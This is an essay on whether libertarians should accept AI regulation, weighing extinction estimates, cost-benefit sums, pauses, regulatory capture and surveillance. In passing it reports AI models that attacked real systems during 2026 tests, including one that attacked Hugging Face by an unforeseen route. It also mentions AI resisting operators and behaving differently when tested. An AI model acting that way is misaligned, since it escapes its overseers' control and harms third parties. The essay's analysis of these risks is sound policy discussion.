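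Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, and the higher median may be due to the wording of the question.

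Some of the surveys people cite are about catastrophe rather than extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) mentions a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but such a war might leave survivors.

The figure that troubled Greenhut came from Evan Hubinger, who wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Hyden's article for the R Street Institute. Hubinger knows more than most people about what the newest models can do, but he also chose to spend his career on this danger, and people who make that choice tend to have already thought it serious. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below that of an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist.

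| Who | When | How | What | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Tournament with months of debate | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts | 2022 | Same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10% (medians), depending on wording |
| Yann LeCun | Reported in 2025 | Personal judgment | "Doom" from AI | Well below 1% |
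| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Personal judgment | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |

These numbers describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. Hubinger's figure would presumably be higher if it covered the whole century. MIRI's estimate of more than 90 percent is over 200 times the superforecasters'.

Narayanan and Kapoor find this spread unsurprising, because forecasters have neither similar past events to count, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do. The estimates reflect how worried people are and are not measurements of the risk.

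We can check forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the technology, the superforecasters more badly, which makes their 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk a little less reassuring. But a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI will improve may still be right about extinction, and the organisers found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views on extinction.

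The estimates show that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible. Even 0.38 percent is about one in 260. Sceptics can fairly say that the estimates don't prove the risk is real. But they sometimes also treat the danger as tiny, which doesn't follow, because a probability that nobody can know might be large.

### Counting lives

A consequentialist who has to decide now can still work out what each estimate would imply. The basic formula is:

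expected deaths averted = *p* × *r* × *N*

Here *p* is the probability of extinction, *r* is the share of that risk a rule removes, and *N* is the number of people alive, about eight billion. If a rule removes a tenth of the risk and *p* is 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' estimate, the expected number of lives saved is 0.0038 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or about 3 million. At 1 percent it is 8 million, and at 10 percent it is 80 million.

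Three million is about two and a half times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. But it is an average, so it doesn't describe the likely outcome. The rule would most likely save nobody, because humanity would have survived without it, and it has a small chance of saving everyone. The result also depends on *r*, which could be zero or negative, and whether regulation removes any of the risk is a separate question.

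Opponents of regulation reply that slowing AI down also causes deaths. James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, uses the example of golden rice, which was genetically engineered to supply a nutrient that many children in poor countries lack. His *Rules for Robots* cites estimates that regulatory setbacks delayed the rice by as much as ten years. *The Folly of AI Regulation* (Yun, 2024) argues more generally that a rule can prevent a particular harm and still leave people worse off if it slows innovation enough.

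About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million deaths, or 0.375 percent of eight billion people. So a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points. The table applies this threshold to the three probabilities.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths averted by removing a tenth of the risk | Longest delay worth accepting for that | Share of the risk a one-year delay must remove |
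|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3 million | 37 days | 99% |
| 1% | 8 million | 97 days | 37.5% |
| 10% | 80 million | 2 years 8 months | 3.75% |

If AI would save so many lives, someone who trusts the superforecasters should therefore reject almost any long pause. But someone who agrees with Hubinger could accept a pause of several years, provided that developers used the time to make AI safer, since otherwise the pause would only delay the risk.

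But the assumption about medicine is generous. AI would have to discover the cures, and people would still have to test, manufacture and pay for them. If AI prevented only one death in twenty, the threshold would fall from 0.37 to about 0.04 percentage points. Doctors could also still use existing models during a pause on training more powerful ones.

The threshold also depends on how much life each person loses. Many of the people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill every child. If a patient saved by AI would live another ten years on average, and extinction would take forty years from the average person, the threshold for a year's delay drops to about 0.09 points. If AI could stop ageing, people who died during the delay would lose centuries of life, but so would everyone killed by extinction, and the threshold would go back up to about 0.37 points.

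AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* claims that the usual warnings become much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimated in 2020 that engineered pandemics had a one in thirty chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, or roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if AI would have removed all of this risk at once, the threshold for a year's delay would rise only from about 0.37 to 0.41.

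No single probability justifies coercion in general, because some rules do much more harm than others. By the formula, a rule that does harm equivalent to *C* deaths breaks even when the probability of extinction is *C* divided by *r* × *N*. A year's delay that removed a tenth of the risk would need a probability of at least 3.75 percent. A mandatory safety test that removed the same share of the risk, and did harm equivalent to a thousand deaths, would need only about one in 800,000. A libertarian should add something to *C* for the loss of liberty. That would raise both thresholds, but only an enormous value for liberty would bring the test's threshold close to the delay's.

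### Pascal's mugging

The danger of this sum is that a large enough loss can make any probability seem important. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Eventually the reward is so large that handing over the wallet is the better bet, even if the mugger is almost certainly lying. Broughel thinks people who warn of extinction make much the same argument when they treat any sacrifice as worthwhile to reduce the remotest chance of it. In such cases he would rely less on cost-benefit analysis and ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works.

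The seriousness of this objection depends on whose lives are counted. If only people now alive count, a one in a billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, which could not justify a police state. But some philosophers also count everyone who might ever live. On that basis, Bostrom calculated in 2003 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. A government that reasoned this way could justify doing almost anything to its people, so libertarians have good reason to resist this reasoning.

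The probabilities in the AI debate are much larger than Pascal's. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove drunk about 127 million times in 2020. About 11,650 people died that year in crashes involving a drunk driver, or about one for every 11,000 trips. Nearly everyone thinks that risk justifies police in stopping drunk drivers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the term "Pascal's mugging", thinks extinction is likely, so his argument for regulation doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

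Broughel is right that officials should ask for evidence, since anyone can attach a 1 percent chance of disaster to a technology they dislike. But the evidence will have to be indirect, for example from tests of whether AI systems resist their operators. Opponents of regulation can also fall for Pascal's mugging, which means giving too much weight to a tiny chance of an enormous harm. Broughel notes that a global totalitarian regime would be a kind of existential threat, but a remote chance of permanent tyranny is no more reason to reject every safety test than a remote chance of extinction is to accept every restriction.

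### Who has to prove what

Nobody can measure the probability of extinction, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will usually lose. The precautionary principle holds that when an activity might do serious and irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delaying preventive measures. Druzin and colleagues consider it a general principle of international law and argue that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI to prevent extinction. They add that most experts who issue warnings don't claim that extinction is likely, only that its probability is unclear. Adam Thierer's default of permissionless innovation instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a developer.

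Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, and Broughel agrees. Selling golden rice and keeping it off the market were both risky, so a rule against taking risks would have forbidden both. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, replies that uncertainty has never stopped governments from acting. It cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, though the last is a poor example because delaying golden rice carried its own risks. The article acknowledges that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

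Permissionless innovation has the same weakness in reverse, since letting developers go ahead is also risky, so its defenders allow exceptions. Thierer accepts a ban when the danger is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. Broughel thinks the strictest oversight can make sense when a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

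Neither of them says what probability counts as high. Drunk driving is illegal although it kills someone on only one trip in 11,000, so a libertarian who supports that law can't consistently demand that extinction be "fairly likely" before the state regulates AI. He can object that the figures for drunk driving come from millions of real trips, while those for AI come from people's opinions. Demanding better evidence in this way is more reasonable than demanding a higher probability. But if legislators wait until the danger is immediate, they may act too late.

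Broughel also argues for a default in favour of liberty by listing eight scenarios, which differ in whether AGI is possible, how dangerous it is and what preventing the danger would cost. In four of them the best response is what he calls resilience, letting markets make society richer and better able to cope. In the other four either resilience or prevention might be best, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. Counting scenarios ignores how likely each one is and how bad a mistake would be. Broughel acknowledges that with an existential risk society may get only one chance. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, a commentary republished by Cato, calls for "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance". This has the same difficulty, because people can improve a rule after its first failure only if they survive it.

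Sunstein, whom Broughel cites against precaution, makes an exception for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where officials face potentially catastrophic risks and can't assign probabilities to them. It may then make sense to choose the policy whose worst result is least bad, a method called maximin. If the worst result of building superintelligence is extinction, and the worst result of waiting is ten lost years of medical progress, maximin recommends waiting. Sunstein would still have officials consider the downsides of precautions, because otherwise they could ban almost anything.

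This exception turns one of the sceptics' best arguments against them, because the more convincingly they show that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, the closer AI comes to the kind of case Sunstein had in mind. Libertarians can answer that regulation also has a terrible worst case, permanent tyranny. Applying maximin then requires deciding whether that would be worse than extinction.

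### Why a rights-based libertarian may reject the sum

A rights-based libertarian can refuse to do this arithmetic, whatever the numbers are. One reason is Nozick's objection to adding up gains and losses across separate people. Another is that a statistic is a poor reason to coerce a particular individual. Suppose a thousand people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them bought tickets. Any given spectator probably sneaked in, but no decent court would make him pay on that evidence alone. The libertarian may say that a survey of researchers likewise proves nothing against the company that the state wants to stop.

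The comparison suits punishment better than prevention. Health officials sometimes quarantine travellers exposed to a deadly disease, even though most turn out not to have it. A libertarian who accepts quarantine already allows the state to restrain people who have probably done nothing wrong and may not be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not libertarians, raise a related objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think requiring a licence to develop certain models would violate this principle, but funding research into defences would not. They add that nobody knows how to quantify such a violation, so it can't simply be counted as one more harm in the calculation.

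But the belief that AI is safe is controversial too. If a frightened neighbour broke into a data centre and pulled out the cables, the police would arrest him, and he could complain that the state was coercing him because of a belief he reasonably rejects. The libertarian will answer that the police are only protecting property. That is a good answer if the company's use of its property endangers nobody, but the neighbour denies this.

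A libertarian who refuses to weigh lives saved against lives lost also can't oppose a year's delay on the grounds that it might lead to 30 million deaths, because that argument relies on the same arithmetic. The principle that the state may not coerce one person to save many others also implies that a company may not endanger one person's life to cure many others. A rights-based libertarian can still object that a ban stops patients from buying treatment from willing sellers, provided that the sellers endanger nobody else in making it.

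## Would regulation lower the risk?

The calculations above assumed that a rule would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. Many opponents of regulation think the true share is closer to zero. If they are right, people who accept AI regulation give up liberty for little or no improvement in their chance of survival. Some critics think regulation would increase the risk, making a country that regulates AI both less free and more likely to perish. A libertarian can hold this view while accepting everything MIRI says about the danger.

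### What officials can know

The oldest version of the argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 he wrote that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less or find substitutes without being told why. Each relies on knowledge of their own business. Hayek argued that central planners would do worse, however clever they were, because they could not collect all this knowledge from millions of people. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applies this to AI and holds that no federal agency could match "the distributed intelligence of a free society". *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) uses the same reasoning against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who favours broad regulation, and points to the many independent suppliers behind every AI system.

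In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 29, 2026), Adam Thierer applied Hayek's ideas to the American debate. Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders and others had called for a pause, or for new government powers over alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Thierer thinks these calls repeat the old planners' habit of treating society as a maths problem. He quotes the 1974 Nobel lecture in which Hayek warned against the "pretence of knowledge", and asks, "Aligned with whose values? Imposed by whose authority?"

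Those are good questions to ask an agency that wants to decide which opinions a chatbot may express. They have less to do with extinction, because MIRI argues that developers can't reliably give a system *anybody's* values. Thierer also says that alignment is not an equation someone can compute, which, if true, is another reason to worry about building a superintelligence.

Hayek's account of prices also fails to cover this risk. The price of tin carries information because people who use tin have to pay for it. Nobody has to pay for creating a 1 percent chance of extinction, so no price gives a developer a reason to cut back. A prohibition also requires much less knowledge than a plan. An official who decides how many chips each hospital should get has to know a great deal about hospitals, while one who enforces a limit on training runs mainly has to measure computing power. Choosing the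 right limit is harder. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a competitive economy was compatible with bans on certain poisons, or with rules about how to handle them.

Koopman and Frazier (2026) of the Abundance Institute, which opposes a pause, make a better version of the knowledge argument. They argue that people can design institutions only for technology they understand, and "you only understand it by building and deploying it". Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, applies this argument to the AI intrusions of 2026. Anthropic and Meta had mistakenly given models internet access during tests, and Anthropic's model treated the real systems it found there as part of the exercise. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a route its testers had not foreseen. Londoño regards these incidents as lessons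 in how to build better tests. He fears that a pause would erase the technological lead that defenders of computer systems have over attackers.

People did learn from these incidents. But a pause on more powerful models would leave the existing ones available for study, and much about them is still unknown. Also, testers can learn from an escape only if the escaped model is too weak to do lasting harm.

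### What politicians want

Even officials who knew how to lower the risk might not want to. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that a politician gains little by preventing extinction, because most of the people it would kill live outside any one government's borders and the disaster would probably come after the next election. He points to public debt and climate change as problems that governments leave to future generations. Military AI gives a government power over its rivals right away, so Tabarrok expects regulators to hold back civilian AI while armies develop theirs quickly. He thinks governments did this with nuclear technology, building bombs while cracking down on power stations.

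Tabarrok adds that a campaign can succeed and still backfire. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, which now has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms. In 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

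One commenter on LessWrong asked why anyone should then trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that markets look further ahead than politicians do. A farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This is true of farms, but a company's owners would not bear most of the losses from a disaster, as Soares pointed out in arguing for insurance. A company's shares might still be very expensive if investors expected it to bring either enormous wealth or the end of the world.

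Politicians have also gone further than Tabarrok expected. He wrote that no government would even consider rules against AI systems that act against human interests. Two years later, Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence, though it may never pass. The nuclear record is also less bleak than he suggests. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Although those nine kept their own weapons, as Tabarrok would predict, they and many other countries cooperated to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

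Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now campaigns on AI risk, complained that supporters of regulation already know about these failings but think governments have to try anyway, because the danger is even greater without regulation. Another commenter objected that people who expect doom should be especially careful not to make things worse, since their best hope is that they are wrong. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

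Two people can agree completely about how badly governments behave and still disagree about regulation, because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous. The choice is similar to deciding whether to have surgery. If an operation kills one patient in five and cures the rest, someone with an 80 percent chance of dying without it should have it, but someone with a 10 percent chance should not.

### What companies would do with the rules

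Regulatory capture happens when the companies that an agency oversees end up steering it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to it because the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Those firms can present what they already do to the government as "best practices", knowing that poorer rivals will struggle to comply. Capture need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, because officials need experts and most of the experts work in the industry. Supporters of regulation conceded as much early on, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

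The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares a pause to India's License Raj, the system of industrial permits that followed independence. Large Indian firms hired lawyers and made friends in government, while the rules kept small producers from growing. On this view, a pause would protect whichever AI companies are already ahead.

Some critics also suspect that the companies talk about extinction to get such protection. Alexander (2026) has a good answer in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparable. Dario Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can also capture an agency.

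It is less clear that regulatory capture would make extinction more likely. Capture usually raises prices and weakens competition, and if fewer companies raced to build superintelligence, everyone might even be a little safer. Capture becomes dangerous when an agency goes easy on the companies at the frontier. Kokotajlo thinks a system built on safety tests would probably end up pausing everyone except the big corporations that most need to pause, and he says this worry was part of the reason he left OpenAI. He sees some appeal in a plain pause because it would give lobbyists less to weaken. Capture is therefore a better argument against complicated rules than against blunt ones, which is awkward for libertarians because blunt rules usually restrict liberty more.

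### Rules that stop the wrong work

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes its case through short invented stories. In one, a safety researcher at an AI company wants to investigate a new model's dangerous abilities. Her manager tells her to work instead on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve it otherwise. In another, a small group can't get permission to use enough chips for a harmless experiment on how AI systems work inside, while defence contractors routinely get approval for their projects.

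Anyone who has dealt with a hospital ethics board will find the stories plausible, but they can't show how common such failures would be. They also assume that companies would otherwise spend the time on safety, when a company in a race may just as easily put its researchers to work on the next product.

A further story has the United States ban most AI research, after which the researchers leave for other countries. Within one to four years the danger is back, in places that care less about safety. A little arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent if unregulated American companies build the first superintelligence, and a law halves it to 5 percent. But there is also a chance *m* that the law lets a more careless country get there first, with a 20 percent risk. The total is then

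5% × (1 − *m*) + 20% × *m*

which is more than the original 10 percent if *m* is above one in three. If foreign developers were only as careless as unregulated Americans, the total could never exceed 10 percent. So this objection requires foreign developers to be more dangerous than American ones, and not merely free to carry on.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that if America paused AI development alone, the money, chips and talent would regroup out of democratic reach. Voters have some influence now, he says, because several private companies lead the field and democracies control most of the supply chain. Supporters of a pause answer that they want a treaty. Leicht doubts they would get one, because a single country that stays out could become a haven for AI development. He also argues that politicians facing an election would pass the domestic ban, claim victory and leave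 the treaty for later.

This is a serious objection to an American law that ignores China. Amodei's September essay tries to answer it by proposing a deal with China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that the deal would limit how fast either country may use AI to automate AI research. Without a deal, a pause can last only about as long as America's lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such pauses mathematically and finds that a leader pausing alone has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, but this mostly restates the model's assumption that the rival needs 12 months to catch up. Nobody knows how long catching up would really take, though Abiri's evidence of a shrinking gap suggests the time may be short.

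### What the public would know

Writing in Reason, Matthew Petti objects to the secrecy that a ban on uncontrolled research would create. He argues that the public would neither understand the state of AI nor have the technology to defend itself against harmful uses. When anyone can download and test a model, an outsider may find a flaw that its maker missed or kept quiet about. If only a few approved companies are allowed to do the research, everyone else has to take their word for what the systems can do, including whether they are dangerous enough to justify the ban.

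Petti has a strong case against rules that outlaw open models and independent research, though those rules would also keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. He has no case against rules that force companies to reveal more. Kokotajlo, for example, demands at a minimum that companies tell the public what their most advanced internal systems can do, so that nobody can build AGI in secret. He would also make them publish their reasons for believing the systems are safe, so that outsiders could see if they were poor. Without any regulation, a company may keep all of this to itself.

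### The value of delay

Libertarians who favour AI rules can grant most of these criticisms. Governments do bungle things, they say, but in familiar ways, usually by making everything slower and more expensive. Libertarians normally object when drug regulators delay drugs and planning offices delay houses, because people need both. But delaying a product that would kill everyone keeps people alive, so these libertarians are counting on government to slow AI development and give researchers time to learn how to build a superintelligence safely. They do not expect officials to solve any technical problem, or mandatory tests to catch a dangerous superintelligence.

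Regulation could still be a mistake if the delay came with something worse, such as dictatorship. Suppose the chance of a good outcome without regulation is 10 percent. Regulation delays superintelligence by ten years, and researchers use that time to raise the chance of a controllable superintelligence to 20 percent. If three quarters of those cases end in dictatorship, the chance of a good outcome falls to 5 percent.

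Critics also doubt that a pause would slow AI down. If a law stops companies from training larger models, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep improving algorithms. The unused capacity that builds up is called an overhang. If the available computing power doubled every year, there would be eight times as much after a three-year pause, and companies could make three years' progress at once. Leicht thinks there is little or no overhang today, because AI developers already use about as much computing power as they can get, but a pause might create one.

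An early delay may also teach researchers little about safety. If the world had stopped making computer chips for a year in 2003, researchers would have learned almost nothing about controlling today's AI, since they had nothing like it to study. For this reason, some critics would rather delay the release of new models than their training, so that safety researchers can work on the most capable systems. But the intrusions of 2026 took place during tests, so a rule that applies only at release would not have prevented them.

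Kokotajlo accepts that timing matters. He guesses that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause, and would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance of disaster not much above 10 percent, replied that hardly any policy could reduce it by that much. He would want a one-year pause to lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7 percent of people die each year. This is roughly double the threshold above, which assumed that AI would prevent only half of all deaths. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could lower the risk enough, but he doubted people's explanations of how it would help.

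*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how a pause in AI development affects risk when computing power keeps growing. A company that pauses spends longer with its current AI system, which adds risk if that system is dangerous. When it resumes, it has more computing power and moves through the later, more dangerous systems faster, so it spends less time with them. In the mathematical model, an early pause lowers the risk, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The early pause helps only if moving twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous per month. If haste makes people disproportionately careless, the computing power that built up during the pause can make it a net harm.

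The model compares risks over time but can't predict what researchers would discover. If they learn most from nearly dangerous systems, as Kokotajlo believes, a late pause might still be worth its extra risk. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to help only if AI is a large part of the total risk, since a safe superintelligence could reduce the other dangers.

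Governments could prevent an overhang by limiting chips as well as training, which is roughly what Yudkowsky proposes. Stopping better algorithms would be much harder and more oppressive, because officials would have to forbid people from developing and publishing ideas.

### Aeroplanes, reactors and cars

Both sides also appeal to history. The investor Marc Andreessen compares resistance to AI with Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. John Quiggin (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, replies that Parliament had passed them for steam engines and dropped the flag in 1878, before there were petrol cars. Britain later abolished its speed limits, in 1931, and in 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people. The next year the government introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in towns, and deaths fell by more than 10 percent in the first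 year. They are now below 2,000 a year, partly because of safer cars and better medicine.

Civil aviation is the more common example of successful regulation, and *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* mentions it as one model for binding AI standards. According to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, airlines worldwide had one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 they had one for every 13.7 million, which makes flying about 39 times safer. Regulators don't deserve all the credit, because airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes and jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, but some rules clearly helped. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing 92 people, the US government required large passenger planes to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close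 to the ground, and crashes of this kind became much rarer.

The same history also gives libertarians some support. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules, and flying continued to get cheaper and safer. Regulatory capture was a problem in aviation too. The government had let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane until Boeing fixed it.

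That ability to correct mistakes is the part of aviation that applies least well to superintelligence. The warning device, the repaired 737 and hundreds of other improvements came after people had died and investigators had studied the wreckage. Other practices don't require a disaster. Engineers bend a new aircraft's wings well beyond any load they expect in flight, and pilots report near misses. AI companies could do something similar, and the intrusions of 2026 might count as near misses. But a clever AI system, unlike an aeroplane, might behave differently because it is being tested.

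Regulation of US nuclear power mainly raised costs. The government tightened its rules after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, an accident with no known deaths. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that the reactors completed after the accident cost a median of 2.8 times as much as those completed before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia later started up seven years late and cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Safety rules were one cause, but Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT also blamed less productive construction work. Meanwhile, utilities burned more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

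It is hard to say how much safety Americans got for this money. As far as anyone knows, radiation from their commercial reactors has killed no member of the public, either before or since the stricter rules. The rules may have prevented a catastrophe, or there may have been none to prevent. If people survived under rules meant to prevent extinction, they would have the same doubt about whether the rules had saved them or had been unnecessary.

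For anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, though, the nuclear example is encouraging. American regulators helped bring a powerful industry almost to a standstill without having to wait for a deadly accident. AI companies would be harder to stop, because utilities could make the same electricity from coal and gas, while nothing else on sale would replace a superintelligence. France also kept building reactors, which came to supply about three quarters of its electricity. That did Americans no harm, but a foreign superintelligence could harm them, as in Yudkowsky's example of Iceland.

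## Could the power to regulate AI end liberty for good?

Most bad regulations waste people's time and money until somebody repeals them. Libertarians also fear regulations that nobody could repeal, because enforcing them had made someone too powerful to remove. Yet one of the clearest arguments for taking that risk comes from a libertarian.

### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

Until a few years ago, the philosopher Michael Huemer thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) describes one that he finds hard to answer and asks his readers for help. Despite the title, he defends only "a pretty intrusive state", not censorship or prison camps.

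Huemer begins by noting that nearly every technology has become more powerful and taken less money and skill to use as it advanced, while people could still use it for harm. Jet aircraft, which let ordinary people cross oceans cheaply, also let nineteen hijackers kill thousands. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything. Huemer imagines a cheap genetic engineering device that could make either an adorable, long-lived kitten or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS. Among eight billion people, somebody will want to make the virus.

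Free societies have been able to tolerate some extra crime because a lone criminal could do only limited damage. Only governments could kill more than a few thousand people. Huemer thinks that once any individual can kill everyone, all people may need to be closely monitored at all times so that others can intervene as soon as someone starts an attack. He would apply this to government officials most of all.

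The monitoring would have to catch nearly every attempt to destroy the world. If one person in a billion tried each year, there would be about eight attempts a year. Even if the police stopped 99 percent of them, the chance of extinction would be about 8 percent a year, and humanity would probably be gone within nine years. To keep the risk below 10 percent over a century, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 7,600.

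Nick Bostrom published a similar idea, the vulnerable world hypothesis, in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of benefit and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The atomic bomb would have been one if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make it at home from glass, metal and a battery.

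The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people want very different things. The remedies are much more effective policing and much stronger global government. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that lets officials watch for forbidden work.

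Bostrom did not assert that the hypothesis was true, and he warned that the remedies could produce a lasting tyranny. He also counted the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation. Humanity would survive that, so part of his argument concerns catastrophic risk rather than extinction.

AI could be a black ball in two ways. An open-weight model might one day help a lone amateur design Huemer's virus, and then anyone could be a danger. The other danger is a superintelligence, but for now only a few rich companies can afford to attempt one, so regulators could watch those companies without watching everyone.

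### Defences, and the state as a danger

Huemer considers two milder alternatives and doubts both. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but officials may not foresee every way to destroy the world. Or people could build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper than defending. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, US defence secretary Robert McNamara said that America would build more missiles, which cost less than the means to shoot them down.

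Some defences are easier than defence against missiles. A phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, and with good encryption nobody without the key can practically read it. A vaccine can cost a few dollars and protect someone for years. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, also expects technology to give people ever more power to damage the world, but he treats safety as something a civilisation can supply along with it. Huemer can reply that defenders have to win every time, so good defences against other weapons won't save anybody if there is one weapon against which no affordable defence works.

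Another suggestion from Huemer's readers is to make manufacturers pay heavily for what buyers do with their products, so that gun makers, for example, would investigate their customers. Libertarians might prefer this to a government watch list, but it has the same problem as insurance against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. A company that had to know everything about its customers would also be running its own surveillance system.

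Another reader pointed out that the state has helped small groups destroy whole peoples more effectively than any technology has. Huemer agreed, but answered that this doesn't help anyone decide what to do about dangerous individuals. His answer is fair as far as it goes, but his reasoning about human variety also applies to rulers. Suppose each new head of a monitoring system has a 5 percent chance of being someone who would use it to stay in power for good. After fourteen heads, or seventy years if each serves five, it is more likely than not that at least one such person has held the job.

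Total monitoring might not work very well, either. Huemer assumes that the Soviet bloc had little ordinary crime because people feared the state. One reader, whose parents had travelled there, agreed about violence but described an enormous amount of bribery and theft of state property, with a few nylon stockings enough to buy almost any favour. A monitoring system that must catch all but one attempt in 7,600 would fail if its watchmen were that easy to bribe.

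### Why chips are not like uranium

Hardly anyone proposes freedom tags as a way to prevent superintelligence. The usual proposal, as in Yudkowsky's plan, is to control AI chips the way governments already control uranium. But uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it to the power station and stop there, without needing to know who is using the electricity or what for.

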